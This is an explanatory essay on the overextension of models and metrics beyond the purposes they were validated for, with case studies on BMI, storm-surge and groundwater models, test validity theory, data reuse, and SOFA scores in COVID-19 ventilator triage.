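# Reuse of locally adequate models and metrics beyond their intended scope

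## What does it mean to use a model or metric beyond its scope?

People often use models and metrics as stand-ins when they reason and make decisions. A forecaster uses a model of the atmosphere, and a bank uses a credit score because it cannot know whether a borrower will repay. Usually somebody has checked the stand-in for at least one purpose. Sometimes people then use it for another purpose, for which nobody has checked it, and trust it just as much. This happens in medicine, lending, criminal justice and finance, and recently in the testing of AI systems.

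The body mass index (BMI), which doctors use to judge whether someone weighs too much, is a good first example because its formula is simple and its uses have been documented for almost two centuries.

### From a footnote to a diagnosis

BMI is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. The square comes from Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian statistician who was looking for the laws that govern human populations and took a special interest in the "average man". In a footnote of 1835 he observed that adults' weight grows roughly as the square of their height. (If tall people were scaled-up copies of short people, it would grow as the cube. Quetelet knew this, and noted that they aren't.)

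Heymsfield, Sorkin and colleagues (2024) retrace Quetelet's derivation in *Weight/height2*. He compared the 12 shortest and the 12 tallest people of each sex. The short men averaged 1.511 m and the tall men 1.822 m, a ratio of about 5 to 6. Their weights per metre of height were 36.7 and 41.4 kg, which he took to be in the same ratio. That would make weight proportional to height squared, but 36.7 to 41.4 is nearer 8 to 9, and the men's figures give a power of about 1.6. Larger samples gave powers closer to 2. Benjamin Gould got the square from 16,377 American Civil War soldiers in 1869, and Heymsfield and colleagues' own fit to 614 young American men gives a power of 2.09.

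Quetelet did not propose an index, as the epidemiologist Katherine Flegal (2022) points out in *How Body Size Became a Disease*, nor did he ask what it means for a particular person to be heavier than the rule predicts. In 1972 the American physiologist Ancel Keys and four colleagues gave the ratio its present name and proposed it as an indicator of fatness. Their paper, *Indices of relative weight and obesity* (reprinted in 2014), compares four measures of relative weight in 7,424 healthy men from 12 groups in five countries. The team judged each measure by how little it varied with height and how closely it tracked body fat, which they estimated from skinfold thickness and, for 428 of the men, from body density. Weight divided by height squared did slightly better than weight divided by height. The ponderal index (the cube root of weight, divided by height) did worst.

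BMI was slightly better than the alternatives, but still not a very good measure of fatness. Heymsfield and colleagues report that its correlation with skinfold thickness was 0.85 among students and 0.66 among executives. Squaring these correlations shows that BMI accounts for 72% of the variation in fatness among the students and 44% among the executives. Keys recommended the index for research, though without much enthusiasm, and according to Flegal he objected to using it to label people overweight. The abstract does praise its applicability "to all populations at all times", a broad claim given that the sample included no women. The phrase probably meant only that BMI doesn't need a table of average weights for the local population, as the rival method, percentage of average weight, does. That makes BMI easy to compute in any population, but doesn't show that it works in all of them.

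In 1981 the nutritionist John Garrow suggested BMI boundaries at 25, 30 and 40, and said openly that only convenience could justify them. An expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) used the same three numbers for grades of *overweight* in its 1995 report. The committee declined to define obesity by BMI because nobody had established how much fat counts as obesity. In 1997 a second WHO consultation kept the cut-offs but relabelled a BMI of 30 or more as "obesity". Flegal (2023), in *Use and Misuse of BMI Categories*, notes that the consultation did this without discussion and described its table as agreeing with the earlier one. She also reports that the International Obesity Task Force, which drug companies funded almost entirely, had given the WHO a substantial grant for the consultation and had written the draft of its report.

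American guidelines adopted the new terms in 1998. Twenty years later, clinicians assessed BMI in more than 96% of visits under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. The US drug regulator uses BMI to specify which patients a weight-loss drug is for, and clinicians use it to diagnose obesity, as *Strengths and Limitations of BMI in the Diagnosis of Obesity* describes.

### Two men with a BMI of 22.3

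Suppose one man is 1.75 m tall and weighs 68.3 kg, and another is 1.65 m tall and weighs 60.7 kg. Their indices are:

68.3 / 1.75² = 22.3

60.7 / 1.65² = 22.3

Both fall in the "normal" BMI band, which runs from 18.5 to 24.9. The heights and weights are invented, but the BMI is that of two real physicians, John Yudkin and Chittaranjan Yajnik, who published a comparison of their own bodies. *Reverse epidemiology of obesity paradox* (Kishore, 2024) reproduces the comparison. Because the two men have the same BMI, it can't show which of them carries more fat. Dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), a scan that measures fat separately from other tissue, put Yudkin's body fat at 9.1% and Yajnik's at 21.2%, which would be about 6 kg and 13 kg at the invented weights.

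A health ministry has a different question. It wants to know how many people are obese, and for that purpose errors about individuals may cancel. If BMI misses ten people who have excess fat and wrongly flags ten who don't, twenty people have the wrong label and the total is exactly right. Something like this shows up in *The WHO BMI System Misclassifies Weight Status in Adults* (2025), which covers 1,351 adults in northern Italy. BMI put 14.1% of them in the obese category and body fat percentage put 13.2% there, yet the two methods disagreed significantly about who belonged in each category. (At the thin end even the totals came apart, at 1.4% against 6.2%.)

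Errors may not cancel elsewhere. In Saudi Arabia, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Body Mass Index, Bioelectrical Impedance Analysis, and Waist-to-Hip Ratio* (2026) found obesity in 24.8% of participants by BMI and in 86.0% by DXA fat percentage. The size of BMI's apparent error depends on the measure it is compared with. Among participants with a BMI of 24.9 or less, 65.1% were obese by fat percentage, but only 1.4% were obese by fat mass index, which is kilograms of fat divided by height squared. Fat percentage and fat mass index both use measured fat, so part of the disagreement is about how to define obesity, which more measurement cannot settle.

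Medical bodies have since tried to separate the use of BMI for populations from its use for individuals. In a policy adopted in 2023, the American Medical Association (AMA) accepted that BMI tracks fat mass in the general population but warned that it predicts less well for individuals. The AMA asks doctors to use BMI together with other measures, and opposes using it as the only ground for denying insurance reimbursement. The Lancet commission on clinical obesity, a group of 58 experts, published its recommendations in *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity* (Rubino, Cummings and colleagues, 2025). It would keep BMI as a surrogate for health risk in populations, for epidemiology and for screening, a position that 98% of the commissioners supported. For an individual, it recommends a direct measurement of fat or a second body measurement such as waist circumference, except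 above a BMI of 40, where a doctor may assume excess fat. The commission does not count excess fat alone as an illness. A diagnosis of "clinical obesity" also requires that the fat has impaired organs or tissues or substantially limited daily activities; otherwise the condition is "preclinical".

The Endocrine Society declined to co-sponsor the commission's report, and its appraisal, *Defining disease or delaying care* (2026), suggests refinements to make the scheme more feasible and equitable. The title's concern about delayed care deserves some weight, because a single number is cheap and quick to obtain, while each further test takes time and sometimes equipment that a clinic may lack.

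### Words for what happened

A *representation* is anything that stands in for part of the world so that people can reason or decide with it. Models, scores, metrics and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems) are all representations. A measure's *construct* is the quality people want it to capture. For BMI this is body fat, or perhaps fat that harms health, and the Saudi figures show how much the choice matters. Fat is hard to measure, while height and weight are easy, so doctors use BMI as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure.

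The *scope* of a model or metric is the set of purposes, populations, users and conditions for which there is evidence that it works. The philosopher Wendy Parker has a stricter account of when a tool is adequate for a purpose. Because scope depends on evidence, it can grow. Keys's study supported using BMI in research as a rough indicator of fatness in men, and a good study of women could have widened that scope.

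*Authority* is the weight people give a representation when they form a belief or make a decision, whether or not evidence supports that weight. A representation can gain authority without its scope expanding. *Overextension* is giving a representation authority outside its scope without new evidence that it works there.

By that definition, a metric can be used beyond its scope and still give the right answer. In the Saudi study, every participant with a BMI of 30 or more also met the DXA fat-percentage threshold for obesity, so a doctor who diagnosed excess fat in them from BMI alone would have been right by that threshold. But a doctor who made the same diagnoses without such a study to rely on would still have been using BMI beyond its scope.

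### Four statistical terms

Much of the evidence on overextension comes from studies of models that predict an outcome, such as whether a patient will fall ill. These studies use a small set of specialized terms.

*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks cases above non-cases. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect. For example, two patients who fall ill have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two who stay well have scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each sick patient with each healthy one gives four pairs. The sick patient scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

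*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should fall ill; if 40 do, the model is badly calibrated for them. A model can rank patients well but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but makes a well-calibrated model understate everyone's risk by half.

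*External validation* means testing a finished model on data from a different place, time or population than the data used to build it. A model might reach an AUC of 0.85 in the hospital that built it and 0.70 in a hospital across the country. The second hospital should base its plans on the 0.70 figure.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. In a well-known example involving BMI, *The paradox of low body mass index and high body fat percentage* (2000) found that Chinese and Malay people in Singapore have the same body fat at a BMI of about 27 as Caucasians have at 30, and that Indians there have it at about 26. A shift can also do harm when only the frequency of a condition changes and the link between the score and the condition stays the same. For example, if 100 people in 1,000 are sick, a test that catches 90% of sick people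 and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones yields 90 true alarms and 90 false ones. If only 10 in 1,000 are sick, the same test yields 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, so the chance that a person who tests positive is sick falls from one in two to one in twelve.

### What overextension is not

BMI works tolerably well as a rough indicator of fatness across a group, and that success is a large part of why using it to diagnose individuals looked like such a small step. A tool that never worked is a simpler problem. If a score has an AUC of 0.5 in the hospital that designed it, using it elsewhere makes nothing worse, and the remedy is to drop it.

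Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. If an employer pays staff to get their BMI under 25, some will lose fat, but others will skip drinking before the weigh-in or let muscle waste. BMI will then track fat less well than it did before the bonus, even though the workforce and the purpose are the same. Overextension doesn't require people to change their behavior. Yudkin and Yajnik had the same BMI without anyone gaming it. The problem exists from the first day of the new use, whereas Goodhart's law takes effect as people respond to the target. In practice, overextension can lead to gaming, since people mostly game a number when something important depends on it.

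Deliberate misuse differs from overextension, which can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. An insurer that rejects a claim on BMI alone, against the advice of its own doctors, knows that BMI is unsuited to the decision and uses it anyway. Such cases call for penalties more than for further studies. Flegal's history includes plenty of money from interested parties, and a reader may well suspect bad faith, but the events make sense even if everyone who adopted the cut-off of 30 sincerely thought it a fair definition of obesity.

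Reuse is common and often justified. Building a new tool for every question would take more effort than most questions justify, and borrowed tools can work well in new settings. Keys took a rule about how weight varies with height and used it as an indicator of fatness, which Quetelet had never done. But he and his colleagues measured thousands of men to see how well it indicated fatness, and they reported how much it missed. By Flegal's account, no comparable check accompanied the new word in 1997. Reuse needs explaining when a model or metric gains authority without new evidence.

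## When is a model adequate, and why does adequacy not carry over?

Before judging whether a model will do a new job, it helps to define what it means for the model to do the old one. In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) treats models as tools and asks, roughly, whether somebody can do a particular job with a given model.

A purpose, on this account, is a goal such as predicting, explaining or teaching. A model is adequate for a purpose in one *instance* if using it achieves the purpose that time. It is adequate in a *type* of use if using it that way is very likely to achieve the purpose, and how likely is likely enough depends partly on the stakes. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the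 same procedure would often give wrong answers about other changes in the climate. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model wants to know whether it is adequate in the type of use, and a single success is weak evidence of that.

Some purposes allow for partial success, so Parker adds a notion of *fitness*, which comes in degrees. The possible results can be ranked from barely acceptable to the best anyone hopes for, and a model is fitter the higher up that ranking it is adequate. A flood model that is very likely to predict water levels to within half a metre is fitter than one that is very likely to predict them only to within a metre. But each ranking applies to only one purpose, so the model that is fitter for predicting water levels may be worse for teaching schoolchildren how floods happen.

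### Changing one thing at a time

Parker imagines a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it to predict whether the surge at certain places on the coast will pass a danger level within 48 hours. They follow a set procedure and work in normal conditions, with the power on and a climate like today's.

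Parker's central claim is that a model has to suit five things jointly: a target, a user, a method, the circumstances and a goal. Suppose the surge model suits all five, and then change one while holding the others fixed. (The set-up is Parker's, but most of the failures below are hypothetical.)

A model that is adequate for one target can be inadequate for another. If someone applies a storm surge model built for a coast with a steep sea floor to one where the sea floor is wide and shallow, but leaves the steep sea floor in the code, the model will predict too little surge, because wind piles water higher over a shallow sea floor. As a result, no warning is issued.

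Even on the original coast, a model that is adequate for one user may not be adequate for another. The Center's forecasters know that the model produces false peaks near river mouths, and they discount them. A mayor who doesn't know this reads the same output and predicts a flood that never arrives. On Parker's account, the model doesn't achieve the goal when the mayor uses it. This conclusion doesn't assign blame, and training the user may still be the best remedy.

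A change of method can be harder to notice. Every forecast starts from an estimate of present conditions, and the forecasters might begin to make that estimate from fewer observations. If a simplification in the model amplifies errors in the starting conditions, a small error in the storm's position becomes a large error in where the water is predicted to peak. The same simplification did no harm when the forecasters used more observations.

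Circumstances can change even if everyone keeps using the model as before. A power cut may delay the forecast until after the storm has landed. Over decades, the climate may produce storms unlike any the developers used to set the model's parameters.

Finally, a model that is adequate for one goal may be inadequate for another. Suppose the danger level is 3 m, and the model predicts surges of 3.4, 5.0 and 1.2 m for three storms that actually bring 4.9, 3.5 and 2.6 m. The model is adequate for predicting whether a surge will exceed the danger level, since it is right for all three storms. But an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall needs accurate heights. If she builds it at 3.5 m because the model predicted 3.4 m for the first storm, that storm will top the wall by 1.4 m.

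Even the original goal needs careful wording. If the surge passes the danger level in one forecast out of 50, a model that never gives a warning is right 98% of the time, so it is very likely to achieve the goal of predicting correctly if that goal is read naively. Parker allows a goal to include conditions on how it is reached, such as getting the answer for roughly the right reasons, which would exclude such a model. Counting only the storms that matter would also exclude it. Someone has to decide what success means before any test can show whether the model achieves it.

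### Why a good fit does not confirm the model

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued against the idea that thorough testing can earn a model general trust. They objected to colleagues and agencies who called their models "verified" or "validated". Some of these models were supposed to show whether a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would be safe.

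Part of their argument is purely logical. If a model is right, its output will match the measurements, but a match doesn't prove that the model is right. They compare this to an author who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds the author at home can't conclude that it is raining, because the author may have stayed in on a fine day to finish the paper.

More than one model can produce the same output, and errors within a model can cancel. For example, the water level in a body of rock depends on how much rain soaks in and how easily the rock lets water through. Modellers usually have good measurements of the levels but know little about the rock, so they adjust the figures for the rock until the model reproduces the measured levels. Suppose one model has 100 mm of rain soaking in each year, and another has 200 mm soaking into rock that lets water through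 twice as easily. Both match the measured levels perfectly. But water moves twice as fast in the second model, so waste that takes 1,000 years to reach a river in the first takes 500 in the second. A safety assessment depends on which travel time is right, and the water levels alone can't settle that.

Oreskes and colleagues also doubt modellers' usual safeguard, which is to tune a model on part of the data and test it on the rest. The model typically does badly on the test, so the modeller adjusts it again, and the test data become more tuning data. They call the resulting match "forced empirical adequacy". Even a model that matches the past without this retuning may not stay accurate, because errors too small to notice over the historical record can grow over a longer period, and because conditions change. They cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions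 with what later happened. None of the five models had predicted accurately.

The point about logic has limited force because it applies to every empirical claim, including those that nobody sensibly doubts. A person who calls a model "validated" may also mean only that it has passed some good tests. Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can partly support a model, and that many varied observations support it more. The argument from cancelling errors is stronger because it gives a specific reason why a model might succeed at one task and fail at the next.

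Parker thinks the idea of even partly confirming a model is confused. Modellers simplify on purpose, so they already know that the model is false as a full description of the world. Evidence can instead support the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a given purpose in a given type of use. People who take each success as evidence for the model itself will tend to trust its other results too, including those that the simplifications have made inaccurate.

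The narrower hypothesis is sometimes easy to test. One can check whether a model predicts a wind farm's output accurately enough by comparing a sample of its predictions with the power the turbines produced. Testing a model of a nuclear accident that way would require an accident, so its developers might instead check how well it simulates the spread of other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, Parker notes, good results there may be only weak evidence that the model is adequate for the reactor site. How much success elsewhere counts depends on differences that somebody has to identify and weigh. When the evidence is too weak to support one use of a model, one can choose a less demanding use. For example, climate models may be adequate for showing what changes are possible even where nobody can show that they predict those changes to within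 a stated margin.

A model's adequacy for a purpose doesn't justify the purpose. A team working on Yucca Mountain proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate.

### What makes a test valid?

Psychologists and educators have had a similar argument about tests. In 1989 the American psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted and used, and this view became part of the field's professional standards in the United States. On this view, calling a test valid makes sense only if you also say what the scores are supposed to mean and how people will use them.

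Michael Kane, another American specialist in testing, turned this into a procedure of writing down each step in the reasoning from the test answers to the decision, then looking for evidence for each one. Suppose a college uses an algebra test to decide which students can start calculus. Its argument might run as follows.

1. The graders scored the answers correctly.
2. A student would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
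3. Students who do well on such questions can handle the algebra that comes up in calculus.
4. High scorers do better if they go straight into calculus, and low scorers do better if they take a preparatory course.

If the college later uses average scores to rate its algebra teachers, steps 1 and 2 may still hold. Step 4 is beside the point, and the college now needs evidence that differences between classes come from the teaching and not from what the students already knew. Kane's procedure shows how much of the old argument the college can keep. (Researchers have since applied the same theory to machine-learning benchmarks.)

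*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers a simpler rival view, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A mercury thermometer qualifies because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* (McCullough, 2017) applies the same two conditions to other measuring devices. For some, the trait probably exists, but nobody can be sure that it causes the readings. For others, it isn't clear that the trait exists, and if it doesn't, nothing could measure it.

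The two views differ when someone reuses a test for a new decision. Messick and Kane require a new validity argument, even if the test and the students stay the same. For Borsboom and colleagues, the algebra test stays just as valid a measure of algebra when the college starts rating teachers with it. The rating may be unfair, but that is a fault in the decision. A new population could matter on either view. If the questions are long and some students read English poorly, reading ability may cause much of the variation in their scores.

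BMI shows that a measure can meet the causal definition of validity without being precise enough for a particular use. Body fat exists, and gaining fat raises a person's BMI, so on a literal reading of the definition BMI is a valid measure of fat. Yet the two physicians with a BMI of 22.3 differed more than twofold in their percentage of body fat, because muscle and bone add weight too. Borsboom and colleagues could fairly reply that precision is separate from validity, but a doctor diagnosing a patient needs to know both whether BMI measures fat and how precisely it does so.

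Much of this dispute is about where to use the word "valid", and neither side's position justifies rating teachers with an algebra test without further evidence. But the choice of words has practical effects. If validity is a property of the test, a buyer may see that a test has been "validated" and not check whether it suits the intended use. Extending validity to everything from the scoring to the consequences of the decision makes it easier to lose track of whether the test measures algebra at all. Someone reusing a test is more likely to make the buyer's mistake, and Messick and Kane's usage guards against it better.

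### How adequacy and authority separate

A claim that a model is adequate rests on evidence about a particular use, but people can give the model more or less authority without any new evidence. In *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, Harvard and Winsberg (2022) describe models as tools, at least ideally, and insist that accepting a claim that seems to follow from a model should always be a further decision. People often overextend models by skipping that decision.

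A gap between a model's adequacy and its authority can open when either one changes. If engineers dredge a harbour and change how water flows into it, the surge model may suddenly stop being adequate there, while the town keeps following its warnings. BMI's authority changed when the WHO consultation of 1997 relabelled a BMI of 30 as obesity. Authority can also be too low, as when residents ignore an accurate forecast because the last one was wrong.

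Giving a model more authority can also make it less adequate. Suppose the surge model gives the wrong answer for 10 storms in every 100, and the forecasters who check its output catch 6 of those errors without introducing any of their own. The public gets 4 wrong predictions. Because of this 96% record, a county connects its sirens directly to the model, and all 10 errors now reach the public. The model is unchanged, but the 96% measured the model and the forecasters together, and the county has removed the forecasters. In Parker's terms, it has changed the user and the method.

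### Shouldn't a very accurate model serve many purposes?

One objection is that the five conditions matter only because today's models are crude. As computers improve, the practical obstacles will shrink, and a model's adequacy will depend on how faithfully it represents the world. A faithful enough model should then be adequate for almost any purpose.

Parker grants much of this. High-fidelity models are desirable for many scientific purposes, and someone who knows that a model is accurate in many respects has better reason to try it on a new problem. But fidelity also has drawbacks, some of which will remain even as computers get faster. The developers of a water model for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands needed to compare many possible policies, running to the end of this century, within a five-year programme. A more detailed model that took too long to run would have been useless to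 them. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, likewise argues that philosophers have concentrated on what modellers want to represent and overlooked the compromises modellers must make because their data and measuring tools are limited.

Fidelity also does not guarantee that a model will fit into an existing procedure. Suppose the surge model always predicts half a metre too much, and the forecasters routinely subtract half a metre. If they replace it with a perfect model and keep subtracting, every forecast will be half a metre too low.

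Inaccurate data can also give the right answer. In *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, philosophers Alisa Bokulich and Wendy Parker (2021) extend Parker's account from models to data. They describe a scientist who wants to know whether an asteroid impact coincided with the extinction of the dinosaurs. A dating method could be wrong by several million years and still answer the question, provided that it is precise and shifts both dates by the same amount. The same dates would be inadequate for determining how long ago the impact happened.

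The objection also depends on what "accurate" covers. A clinical trial comparing the arthritis drugs adalimumab and methotrexate may be flawless, but Harvard and Winsberg observe that it doesn't represent the efficacy of sulfasalazine, which its designers left out. According to *Data, Text & Simulation*, an article on the palaeontology blog *Extinct* about Bokulich's work, a dataset that stays very close to the fossils as found also keeps all the biases of the fossil record. Such a dataset is misleading about past life even though it records the rocks faithfully. In practice, people call a model accurate when it has done well on the quantities they checked, as with the two groundwater models whose water levels were perfect. Nobody has a model that is accurate about everything, though such a model would indeed serve many purposes.

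### What if those who make the data don't know what they are for?

The other objection concerns data, which people share more freely than models. Bokulich and Parker hold that data, too, are good or bad only for particular purposes. If a year of rain-gauge readings gives a total that is 8% off, the readings are adequate for estimating rainfall to within 10% but not to within 5%. A meteorologist who also has good wind records and an equation for how much rain the wind keeps out of the gauge may be able to correct the readings and meet the stricter standard. Data can therefore become adequate for a purpose as their users acquire more knowledge or better methods.

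One of their examples shows what checking data for a purpose involves. Shaun Marcott and colleagues reconstructed global temperature over the past 11,300 years from 73 sites, to see how unusual recent warmth is. Their method smoothed out short temperature swings, so it could have hidden earlier warm spells and made the present look more exceptional than it was. They ran the method on artificial data with known swings to see how much it lost. After correcting for the loss, they concluded that recent temperatures were warmer than during about 72% of the period, rather than 82%. The smoothing would have mattered much less to someone interested only in the trend over millennia.

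In the other example, the original purpose was unrelated to the new one. NASA's Curiosity rover carried accelerometers and gyroscopes to help it navigate on Mars. The geoscientist Kevin Lewis and colleagues had to do a good deal of new work, recalibrating the readings and correcting them for disturbances, before they could use them to estimate how gravity changed as the rover climbed Mount Sharp. The result helped to settle how the mountain formed, because it implied that the rock below was too light and porous for sediment ever to have buried it to the mountain's full height of 5 km.

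*A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) argues that evaluating data by their adequacy for a purpose can fail when the people who generate the data are separate from the people who use them. Its case comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computational study of communities of microbes. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory sequences DNA from gut bacteria, discards every sequence that appears only once because most of these are errors, and puts the cleaned data online. The data are adequate for comparing common bacteria in sick and healthy people. Years later, an outside researcher downloads them to count rare species, many of which were discarded with the errors. The laboratory couldn't have assessed the data for a purpose it didn't know about, and the researcher may not know what the laboratory discarded.

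Bokulich and Parker's account suggests a partial reply. They expect data to acquire new purposes, and they ask for records of why a dataset was collected and what has been done to it since. The laboratory need not foresee a later user's question if it states which sequences it removed, though keeping the originals is better still. Parker makes a similar allowance for models, since an evaluator can first establish how accurate a model is in various respects and later judge which purposes it suits. Some producers of genomic data already accept part of this work. Keenum and colleagues (2025, *Frontiers in Bioinformatics*) say that data generators have a responsibility to produce reusable data.

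The reply works better as a defence of the definition than of the evaluation. The cleaned data either are or are not adequate for counting rare species, even if nobody can find out which. But Wallis's complaint is about evaluation, and the knowledge needed for that is divided between the laboratory, which knows how it made the data, and the stranger, who knows what they are for. Good records help only if they include the details that turn out to matter, and nobody can record everything. One could also judge the laboratory by whether it made the data usable as evidence, which Leonelli (2019), in *What Distinguishes Data from Models?*, separates from using them to represent a particular phenomenon. A laboratory could do this well without knowing which phenomenon a later user has in mind, although "usable" still means usable for some range of questions, and somebody has to choose that range.

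Better communication would not prevent every error of this kind. Lewandowski (2026), in *The multi-omics fallacy in microbiome science*, describes researchers who combine data on microbes, their hosts and their environment, and then assume that this has brought them closer to a mechanism, when their measurements and experiments still support only an association. These researchers know what they want to use the data for, but they lack evidence that data good enough to show which microbes accompany a disease are also good enough to show what the microbes do.

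## What happened when scores built for one decision were used for another?

Someone who reuses a dataset badly can rerun the analysis, but a hospital, employer or judge who reuses a score often acts on it once, and someone else bears the consequences. Researchers have studied four scores that people reused for new decisions: an organ-failure score from intensive care, the credit score, a risk assessment for offenders, and the impact factor of scientific journals.

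### Rationing ventilators by organ failure

In 1994 European intensive-care specialists met to agree on a way of recording how badly a patient's organs are failing. Their Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and brain. Totals range from 0 to 24, with higher totals for sicker patients. The 1996 paper that introduced SOFA described it as "designed not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications" (quoted in Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024, *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*). Its designers still accepted that any working measure of illness must also be associated with death, according to *The SOFA score*, a review of its development.

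Doctors went on to use SOFA to predict deaths as well as to describe illness. Among 75,601 patients in American intensive-care units in 2014 and 2015, Sherak and colleagues found an AUC of 0.735 for SOFA, against 0.628 for age alone. This is decent evidence that SOFA can also predict death, at least in ordinary intensive-care patients.

During the pandemic, American states and hospitals wrote *crisis standards of care*, rules for deciding who gets treatment when there isn't enough for everyone. Of 26 ventilator policies in one survey, 20 included SOFA. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares three influential schemes. Pennsylvania's gives first priority to patients who score below 6, while the cut-off is 8 in New York's and 9 in Maryland's. A patient who scores 7 would therefore be in the first group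 in New York and Maryland, but in the second in Pennsylvania.

Robert Raschke and colleagues tested the use of SOFA scores for triage in a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in early 2021 and described in Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021). They reviewed the records of 675 adults with COVID-19 pneumonia who had gone on a ventilator in 18 intensive-care units in the south-western United States. SOFA scores from before ventilation had an AUC of 0.59, not far above chance, while age alone had an AUC of 0.66.

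SOFA may have predicted poorly because most of the patients had failing lungs and little else wrong, so their scores were too similar to distinguish them well. For the lungs, 83.5% had 3 or 4 points, while for each of the other five systems, at least 72% had 0 or 1. ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation* adds that few had totals of 0 to 2, the range in which survival is easiest to predict. But this can't be the full explanation, because in Sherak and colleagues' data the scores of COVID-19 patients varied just as much as those of ordinary intensive-care patients, and SOFA still did worse than age.

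| Patients | AUC of SOFA | AUC of age |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care patients, 2014–15 (Sherak and colleagues) | 0.735 | 0.628 |
| All adults admitted with COVID-19 (Sherak and colleagues) | 0.679 | 0.795 |
| Those of them in intensive care | 0.562 | 0.698 |
| COVID-19 patients about to go on a ventilator (Raschke and colleagues) | 0.59 | 0.66 |

By contrast, *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.883 among 320 patients with severe respiratory distress from COVID-19 at Henry Ford Hospital. But only 111 of them went on a ventilator. A triage officer has to rank patients who all need a ventilator, which is harder than ranking a mixed group where some patients are much less ill than others.

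The largest test since then is *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025). It fitted models to patients on life support at 12 hospitals in the Chicago area and tested them at 10 around St Louis, with a sample that was 90% COVID-positive to imitate a surge. None of these hospitals ran out of ventilators, so the records show how patients fared when nobody had to be refused. At the St Louis hospitals, SOFA had an AUC of 0.54, and sorting patients into New York's three priority groups gave 0.51, which is hardly better than chance. Patients under 40 had a higher average SOFA score than patients over 80 (6.25 against 5.30), so on average they would have had lower priority for a ventilator, even though 5% of them died compared with 31% of the older group.

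*COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)* presents a score built for this purpose, using data from COVID-19 patients at the moment they needed a ventilator. The score did better than SOFA, reaching 0.75 in a validation group where SOFA again had 0.59. The paper describes SOFA as originally designed to predict deaths from sepsis, although SOFA's designers said it was not meant for that.

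#### How SOFA ranked Black and white patients

If one group of patients has higher SOFA scores than another, a plan based on those scores will give more of that group low priority. Judged by the plan's goal of saving the most lives, this is an error only if the scores overstate the group's risk of death. Checking for that error therefore requires comparing death rates between patients from the two groups who have equal scores.

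Miller and colleagues made that comparison for 95,549 Black and white patients in intensive care before the pandemic. In the Pennsylvania scheme's first-priority group, 2.7% of stays by Black patients ended in death, compared with 3.8% of stays by white patients. To equalise the odds of death among those who would qualify for treatment, the team had to raise the cut-offs for Black patients by two points. By that measure, in a severe shortage the scheme would have wrongly moved Black patients out of the first group in 2,601 of 16,688 stays, or 15.6%. Creatinine, which SOFA uses to assess kidney function, may be part of the cause. Black patients have more of it in their blood on average than white patients with equal kidney function. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, which draws partly on the same database, also finds that SOFA overpredicted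 deaths, notably among Black and Hispanic patients.

The evidence from COVID-19 patients is less clear. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* covers 498 patients whom staff scored during a real surge, in case they had to ration. Black patients were nearly twice as likely as everyone else to fall in the lowest-priority group. At five Yale hospitals, *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* finds that Black patients were more likely than white patients to score 6 or more. But Sherak and colleagues studied patients from the same hospitals and found no significant difference in survival between Black and white patients at or above any given score from 3 upwards. This suggests that a high score indicated about the same risk of death in both groups. Their sample was far smaller than Miller's, so they could easily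 have missed a gap of one or two percentage points.

#### The case for using it anyway

In the spring of 2020, planners needed a rule quickly for a disease with little data, and intensive-care doctors already knew the SOFA score. *Simulation of New York City’s Ventilator Allocation Guideline* gives the best defence of a fixed score: it is objective and transparent, treats patients consistently, and may spare clinicians some of the distress of choosing between patients. The simulated guideline did not appear to worsen disparities by age, race or ethnicity, though most of the patients were white or non-Hispanic. The paper also points out that most tests cover only the initial score. Under New York's guideline, staff also reassess each patient after a trial on the ventilator and may give the machine to someone else, and those tests don't show how well this second decision works. That criticism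 is fair, although the paper also cites a study of 103 patients in which the change in SOFA over 48 hours didn't predict survival either.

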